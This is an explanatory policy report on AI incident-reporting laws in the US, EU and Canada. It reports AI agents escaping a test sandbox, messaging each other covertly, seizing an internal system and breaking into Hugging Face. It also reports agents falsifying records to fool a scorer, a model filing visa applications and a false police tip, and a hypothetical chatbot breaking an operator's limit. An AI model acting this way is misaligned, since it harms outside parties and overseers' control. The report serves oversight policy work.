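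The cause of death may also be uncertain, since the patient was presumably already ill and might have died even if the system had worked. The state laws require that the loss of control be one "causing" death or bodily injury, but they don't say how large a part it must play. European law avoids most of this problem by including harm that an AI system indirectly leads to.

The New York law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and it doesn't require the harm to happen there. If the hospital were in Ohio, the company might still have to report to New York, because people in New York use Wren too. California's reporting section doesn't limit where the harm must happen either.

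If the company's lawyers take three weeks to conclude that this was a loss of control, they might argue that the company "discovered" a critical safety incident only on 1 February, which would move California's deadline to 16 February. That argument would probably fail under New York's law, because the company knew the important facts on the first morning.

Because the patient is already dead, the 24-hour rule applies only if other people are still in imminent danger. They would be if the hospital's system is down, or if Wren could make the same repair at other hospitals. The company would struggle to rule that out by Tuesday morning. It's also unclear whether an urgent notice to the police or a health agency replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would send both. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, however imminent the danger. A user's threat to shoot somebody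 wouldn't normally qualify, so these laws don't set a threshold for when companies should refer users to the police.

All of the American and European deadlines depend on what the company knows. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would not shorten the two months before detection. SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the company decides how much effort to put into finding them.

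The financial risk of staying silent about Albany would be small. If all three states treated the silence as a first violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the company would owe $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. A company that wanted to avoid bad publicity might stay silent and rely on the vague wording.

The states could remove much of the doubt by applying the federal definition of a control incident to released models. Wren took a significant action nobody had asked for and broke a limit its operator had set. Under that definition, the company would have to report what happened in Albany even if the patient had survived, and it could file on Monday without first working out what killed him.

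## What did the AI break-ins of summer 2026 show about reporting rules?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. The public found out because Hugging Face noticed and announced the attack. OpenAI then chose to explain its part. A broader reporting duty could have given officials the facts weeks earlier, but only if it had covered the warning signs before the break-in.

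### Who knew, and whom they told

Press accounts disagree about a few dates, so the table follows OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last row comes from the hearing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it can continue |
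| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline; hacking tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face |
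| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the event fell below the reporting threshold |

The accounts differ only slightly on dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) put the first contact on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) counted roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation, but OpenAI's dates put the gap at nine.

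OpenAI moved quickly once it had made the connection, but the delay before that was longer. A team had seen something wrong more than six weeks before the break-in, yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know that agents had built a way to communicate, or why it mattered. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Any law whose deadline starts when "the developer" discovers an incident therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts.

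OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, a spokesperson said in July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the company notified the EU too. But someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the hacking, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

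At the California hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's new portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also acknowledged that the state knew of the summer's incidents from voluntary disclosure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

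### Why California's definition didn't fit

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of event. The break-in clearly fell outside three of them.

Stealing or tampering with a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The agents took code, credentials and data, and nobody was hurt.

The break-ins more closely resembled the law's category of harm from a catastrophic risk, because it covers serious crimes that a model commits without human direction. But nothing in the companies' accounts suggests harm near the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

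The loss-of-control category also requires a death or an injury. One could easily argue that OpenAI lost control, since the agents had left the environment it built to contain them. At the hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident legally while the investigation continued, but his answer would have made no difference without an injury.

Deception is the difficult case because it requires no injury. It must be aimed at the developer and show a higher risk of catastrophe, and deception in tests meant to provoke it doesn't count. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading may be too broad, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Some deception did occur. Outside investigators later found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified parts of those records.

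In every case the investigators saw, though, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The company's lawyers could say that cheating on a test is not an attack on the developer's controls, and that a few small trials of a trick don't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The state could reply that the records are part of how a developer monitors its agents. The company probably has the stronger argument, but the dispute is much less one-sided than Snow's answer implied, which he gave 16 days before the investigators published their evidence.

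In September, a spokesperson for the office defended its position, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That limit is fair for crimes such as the theft of an AI company's customer list. Older data breach laws already cover such thefts, and reports on them would reveal little about AI. At Hugging Face, however, the AI carried out the attack. Snow had drawn this distinction himself when he told legislators that in the summer's incidents "there was no attacker" and no human had directed the intrusions. California could require companies to report such intrusions without making them report every cybersecurity incident.

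### How the other cases came to light

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organisations, because a test environment run by an outside evaluator had an internet connection it shouldn't have had. Anthropic published the results on 30 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing. Meta disclosed a similar case about the same time.

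KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. Another case became public when Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

Anthropic disclosed in October that its model had filed 20 visa applications in May and August. Hoefer writes that the company reported them to the government itself, so even a voluntary disclosure came months after the first application.

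Companies had also shared some cases with researchers before the summer. In May, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

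Voluntary disclosure worked better than a sceptic might have expected. Bauer-Kahan, who thinks SB 53 has "gaping holes", told Snow that what the companies had volunteered was probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law. She has a point, because a company can comply with SB 53 in a couple of paragraphs, while OpenAI published 37 pages. But OpenAI explained itself after its victim had gone public. The German website is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the victim made no announcement, and the public didn't find out until Reuters reported it.

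### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine what its agents had done. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

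OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July. According to the investigators, the dates differ because almost all the data came from the last seven days of the agreed 18-day period. Both periods left out May, when staff first noticed the activity, and 19 July, when agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

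The agreement also excluded from the investigation how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done, and how well the company responded. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did, but not why nobody stopped them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. Members of Congress had asked for key records and received little. OpenAI's technical report partly fills this gap, but it is the company's description of its own conduct, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

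Two other limits would affect even an investigator who was free to direct the inquiry. There was so much data that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

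OpenAI still gave outsiders far more access than any American law required. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, which let them expand their initial set of about 285 records and substantially revise their findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note saying so. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. It would be a better one if the investigators had chosen the questions, as air-crash investigators do, because a company that picks the dates can leave out its own mistakes without hiding any documents.

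### Testing the criteria on real incidents

A separate study of reporting rules, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness that the break-in exposed. The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tested them on ten documented incidents and variations of those incidents. The possible results were "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard".

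Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and a wave of non-consensual deepfakes. Two produced an alert. The criteria discarded the other three: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a military targeting system that existing rules exclude, and a failure to pass on a credible warning about public safety.

The researchers then looked for features of existing laws that would make them miss such events, and found four:

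- **Waiting for harm.** Most of the triggers in SB 53 and the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred. The study counts SB 53's deception clause as the only one that clearly doesn't.
- **Judging each event alone.** At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each might look moderate on its own, but the total was severe.
- **Thresholds that are vague or far too high.** Developers have no practical measure of "serious harm" to health, while a breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both of California's numerical limits.
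- **Looking for a single event.** OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That harm has no start date to report.

For continuing harms, the researchers propose watching for abnormal changes. For example, a rise in the share of users with those signs from 0.07% to 0.1% could itself be a reportable event. European banking rules offer a model for avoiding judging each event alone, because they require firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

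The study's criteria would probably have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because they call for escalating any loss of developer control, whether or not it has hurt anyone. But the study tested only ten incidents, all of them already notable, and the same researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results. A regulator would want to see the criteria applied to a few hundred ordinary malfunctions to find out how many false alarms they raise.

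### Would an earlier report have helped?

If a law had required OpenAI to report each warning sign within 72 hours (New York's limit) or 15 days (California's) of its staff first seeing it, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| What OpenAI's staff had seen | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Alert traced to a hacking test, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
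| Agents in control of an internal system, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Connection with Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The break-in began on 11 July. Before that date, a 15-day reporting deadline would have required a report only on the activity in May, while a 72-hour deadline would have required reports on all three warning signs.

Even a timely report might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's responders, who understood the system far better than a state official could, looked at the evidence on 27 June and let the test continue. An alarm inside the company would have been much faster. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Legislators could require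 a similar procedure alongside any duty to report.

Reports to an authority are more useful for warning other companies. Anthropic searched its old records because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incident. If California had received a report on 10 June and passed on a warning, Anthropic could have started looking about six weeks earlier.

### Three proposals for wider rules

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted to define such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

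That wording would cover Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases. It might also cover some of the activity in May, when agents used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials. But it would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own system in late June, because no third party was involved. It probably wouldn't cover the visa applications either, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised. The proposal clearly improves on SB 53, but it is tailored too closely to the last incident. The federal agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident, which covers significant actions that break an operator's limits, would include all of these.

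GovAI's brief goes further, with seven recommendations. The table sets each beside an event from 2026 that it might have changed.

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation |
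| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Many agents' records had gaps, and none gave the time of each action |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI published its report while states were demanding answers |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure |

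The first two would do the most to reveal such events, and they depend on each other. A law that covered testing but required reports only after an injury would have missed the break-in, and so would a law that covered near misses but only for released models. Independent investigation is the next most important. GovAI points out that even the EU, which OpenAI did notify, doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

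Both proposals would still leave out many smaller models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo written for New York by the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University. They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to what an agent can do, and would instead consider its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Anthropic's witness at the California hearing gave some evidence for the same view by saying that one of the models in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model.

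When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer can't see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. This would capture many more incidents but also put the duty on thousands of firms with no safety staff. Those firms would need tools that make reporting cheaper, which Matias and Zhang also want. The rules could sensibly start with businesses whose agents can move money, change medical records or control physical equipment, whatever the size of the model.

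### Where the investigations stand

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of OpenAI by early September. He doesn't have to rely on SB 53, because in 2025 he approved OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. His office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

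Alabama also opened an investigation in August, after joining a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* counts 15 states in the coalition and says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release, so rules that begin at release would not have applied to it.

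The EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays an October report by Euronews. Formal proceedings could follow, possibly in December, although *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision may slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

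The Commission may first have to show that the AI Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The break-in also happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the EU's broader definition of a serious incident will be of little use for models that escape during a test, and European legislators will have to make the same amendment that OpenAI requested in California.

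## How did Canada's government change when OpenAI alerts the police?

In February 2026, two weeks after a mass shooting, Canadian ministers got several promises from OpenAI without passing a law or issuing an order. The company agreed to give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and regularly check the thresholds its automated systems use. But OpenAI says it had loosened its main criterion for calling the police before meeting them, so the ministers' pressure changed less than the timing suggests.

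### From a banned account to a threat of legislation

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (B.C.). Staff reviewed the conversations, which involved gun violence, and considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert them. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack.

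On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people: her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack (The Associated Press, 2026). The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later, from articles such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

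Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers met them on 24 February. The law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, recounts what followed. Solomon said he was disappointed that the company had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes. OpenAI replied in writing two days after the meeting.

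### What had already changed, and what was new

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), replied that staff had not referred the account in June 2025 because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". At that time OpenAI called the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent and credible, but it has changed what can count as evidence. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who may be about to commit an attack even though they don't discuss its target, means and timing. This suggests reviewers previously looked for those details. Suppose a user of Wren, the imaginary chatbot, writes for weeks about shooting people at a school and mentions owning a gun, but never names a school or a date. Wren's maker would probably just ban the user under criteria like OpenAI's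 old ones, but under the more flexible ones it could ask a specialist in violent behaviour to assess the case and then call the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on these criteria "several months ago", and that it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and found Van Rootselaar's in time. O'Leary didn't say exactly when the criteria changed or mention any review of banned accounts.

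The promises that O'Leary presented as a response to the ministers were more modest. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) led with the two most concrete, the police contact, which the ministers had asked for, and better detection of returning users. Another promise was to periodically review the thresholds at which automated systems flag a conversation, not the threshold for calling the police. The automated systems had correctly flagged the first account, so this promise deals with a part of the process that worked.

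Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered more when he met Solomon and B.C.'s premier, David Eby, within two days of each other. According to *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026), he agreed to report threats directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), give Canadian experts access to the company's safety office and apologise to the town. Bélisle-Pipon also lists a review of previously flagged accounts, which would be the most valuable promise because it could find other people the old criteria had missed. But Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reported only that Solomon had asked for a review of past cases, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had agreed.

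### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April, and later that month OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes its process for users worldwide. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The table compares this policy with O'Leary's letter.

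| What O'Leary told the ministers | Old or new in February | What OpenAI's April policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria don't require a stated target, means and timing | Already changed | Confirms this, but gives no number of referrals |
| Outside experts help with difficult cases | Already in place | Confirms this |
| Canadian police get a direct contact | New, at the ministers' request | Doesn't mention it |
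| Better detection of banned users who return | New promise to improve an existing system | Describes steps to stop new accounts, but not how often they work |
| Periodic review of automated thresholds | New | Promises to keep improving detection, without dates or results |
| Openness about reports to the police | New | Explains the process, but publishes no figures |
| More referrals to local helplines | New promise to expand existing help | Says ChatGPT offers local crisis resources |

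The policy is good evidence that the flexible criteria exist, since publishing a rule makes it easier for courts and customers to hold a company to it. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI applies those criteria. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether referrals to police have doubled since 2025 or barely changed.

OpenAI's record on openness is poor so far. In February, B.C.'s privacy commissioner asked for the company's policies and practices and for details of its chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the company did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. By 30 October, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. The company may have legitimate objections, especially to handing over private conversations while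 it faces lawsuits about them. But that concern doesn't apply to its policies, and in February it promised the federal government more openness about how it reports users to the police.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma (2026), said in September that the leaders' commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected". She was talking mainly about help for survivors and families, so her statement doesn't show that OpenAI failed to change its referral process.

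### The cost of a lower threshold

A lower referral threshold would catch more dangerous people, but it would also send the police to many more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. An automated detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Human reviewers then refer 80% of the dangerous people they see and 1% of the harmless ones.

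| Stage | Dangerous people | Harmless people | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 100 million | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred to the police | 72 | About 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Referred under a looser standard | 81 | About 5,000 | 1.6% |

Dangerous users are so rare that, even with a detector that sounds excellent, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people flagged are dangerous. Careful reviewers improve this a great deal, but only 72 of the roughly 1,070 people referred to the police are dangerous, or about one in 15. The detector overlooks ten other dangerous users and the reviewers dismiss 18, so the process misses 28 in total.

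The share of referrals that are correct is:

aD / (aD + bH)

Here D is the number of dangerous users and H the number of harmless ones. The share of dangerous users whom the detector flags and reviewers then refer is a, which is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The same share for harmless users is b, which is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Since H is a million times larger than D, a tiny change in b matters far more than a large change in a. If reviewers wrongly referred half as many harmless users, the share of correct referrals would rise from 6.7% to about 12.6%. If they instead referred every dangerous user the detector flagged, it would rise only to about 8.3%.

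The last row of the table shows what would happen if the company lowered its threshold and reviewers referred 90% of the dangerous people and 5% of the harmless ones. The police would hear about nine more dangerous people and 4,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 440 more harmless people for each additional dangerous one. If the referrals arrived over a year, the police would receive about 14 a day instead of three. That might be worth it if officers could quickly rule out most cases with a phone call, but it would be much harder to justify if armed officers went to the home of every novelist and angry teenager who was referred.

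The case against a referral in Tumbler Ridge is weaker than these figures suggest. When OpenAI's staff were deciding whether to call the police, the detector had already flagged the account and reviewers had found the conversations serious enough for a ban. People whose accounts reach that stage are much more likely to be dangerous than the average flagged user. Lowering the referral threshold for them would cause far fewer false alarms than lowering it for everyone. OpenAI could help others judge the trade-off by publishing how many accounts it bans for violence and how many of those it refers to the police.

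### Who should set the threshold?

Geist opposes a legal duty to report more users. He sees rules about what a chatbot tells people as very different from rules that make companies monitor what people write. If the reporting standard is too low, innocent users could face police investigations. He also thinks the same duty would probably spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

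Geist accepts that a referral would have been better than a ban in this case, but would judge the company on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He therefore wants OpenAI and similar companies to publish the standards they use and, once a year, how many people they report. If the published standards are too strict, he thinks the government should develop common ones.

Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University who wrote in the B.C. news outlet The Tyee, is just as worried about surveillance but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks the company's promises regulate the people who use AI instead of the AI itself, which he calls "surveillance substitution". People tell chatbots about their distress partly because the conversation feels private. If they learn that it could lead to a police visit, the most vulnerable may stop talking. He notes that nobody has studied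 how large this effect is, so the calculation above doesn't include it. It could still be the greatest harm of a lower threshold.

He would have Parliament define the threshold, with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and the police. An independent body would assess flagged conversations, and the law would require companies to test how their models respond as a user's violent ideas escalate. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made a similar complaint in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), saying that the only people looking at the safety systems are the ones who make money from them.

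Geist and Bélisle-Pipon agree that OpenAI shouldn't be able to set its criteria in secret. They disagree mainly about what should come next. Geist's proposal is the better place to start, because a legislature can't sensibly choose a threshold without knowing how many users companies already report. But publication alone would leave the final decision with a company that has reasons to avoid both bad publicity and a reputation for informing on its customers.

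An independent body would deal with that conflict of interest, but it would reduce privacy because more outsiders would read people's conversations. How much depends on when it reviews cases. In the invented example, it would see about 100,000 people a year if it replaced the company's reviewers, but only about 1,070 if it checked just the cases they chose to send to the police. Checking just those cases would spare many harmless people a police visit, but the body would never see the 18 dangerous people whom the company's reviewers had dismissed.

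### Bill C-34

In June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers major AI chatbots as well as social media. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content, and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

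According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), companies would meet their duties through a digital safety plan, which a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would assess. The plan would be the natural place for a company to disclose when it calls the police. If the commission required this, OpenAI could no longer change its criteria without an outsider knowing. A crisis protocol wouldn't have to lead to more police referrals, though, since it could equally direct a user to a helpline or a trusted friend.

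Some critics find the bill too weak. *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported the province's qualified support in June, and *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) found young Canadians among those asking for a stronger law. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary told the House of Commons heritage committee that the bill should state what a safety plan must cover, including content moderation and "interactive safeguards". Otherwise, companies could leave out the hardest subjects and wait for the commission to object. Her advice would also suit police referrals, because naming them in the bill would settle whether companies must disclose their criteria for alerting police.

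Others think the bill gives the regulator too much power. In *Fixing Bill C-34*, Geist (2026) warns that the commission's broad power to issue orders could threaten free expression, and proposes wording to limit that power. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, reports that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked the committee to make the commission more independent and to build rights protections into safety plans. But much of the dispute is about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the age checks it would require of adults. Police referrals by chatbot companies have received far less attention.

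The committee finished hearing witnesses on 8 December and will consider amendments in the new year. The bill will probably pass because the governing Liberals have a majority, but it will take longer to have an effect. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. If the bill became law in spring 2027, the commission would start making rules some time in 2028, more than two years after the shooting. Until then, OpenAI's promises to Canada are voluntary.

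### The lawsuits and the Criminal Code

The parents of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, and in April the families of seven victims sued the company and Altman in California. Their lawyers told CP24 (2026) that B.C. law doesn't let the estates of murdered children claim damages from OpenAI, and that the children's relatives usually can't recover anything either. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school filed suits. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases because it had withdrawn from mediation.

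The suits give a much more damaging account of June 2025 than OpenAI has. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP. The September suits add that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations influenced such decisions. No court has tested either account.

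The two accounts call for different remedies. If staff applied a poor rule correctly, the flexible criteria should help. If executives overruled staff who had recognised the danger, changing the criteria won't be enough, because executives could overrule staff again.

B.C. filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges in its complaint that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It wants OpenAI to pay for costs such as rebuilding the school. It also wants a court order requiring the company to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Such an order would be binding, unlike the promises in O'Leary's letter.

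OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belonged in B.C., where most of the witnesses and records are. On 7 December it asked the federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison favours OpenAI because a therapist treats a known patient, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met, and because it isn't clear that Van Rootselaar named a victim. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI's staff read the conversations, recognised that they were dangerous and considered calling the police.

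A ruling that companies must warn the police could give them a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases, because they could owe a huge sum for missing one attacker but would face almost no penalty for reporting a harmless user. That would push them towards the last row of the table above, or beyond it. A ruling limited to cases where trained reviewers had found a credible threat would avoid much of this problem.

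The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported on 25 September that Sharma had also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. She argued that clear accountability would change how they behave. Fraser's office replied that the criminal law already applies equally to technology companies and pointed to C-34. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks an amendment is unnecessary, because he expects existing offences and the duties in C-34 to give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Diab's view seems right for now, because prosecutors would need to prove what a company should have done, and C-34 would help to define that.

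### What a test or a report could have revealed in 2025

A stress test of the referral process might have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's old criteria before anyone was hurt. Threat-assessment experts could write 200 case files, half based on people who went on to attack someone and half on harmless users, such as crime writers. The company would set a pass mark in advance, perhaps requiring reviewers to refer at least 80 of the attackers and no more than five of the others. If many of the attackers had not stated all three of a target, a method and a date, reviewers who looked for all three would fall far short of the pass mark. The results would also provide measured review rates to replace the invented ones in the example above.

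Testers could check the ban in a similar way, by closing 100 test accounts and having their owners try to open new ones. In 2025, OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account.

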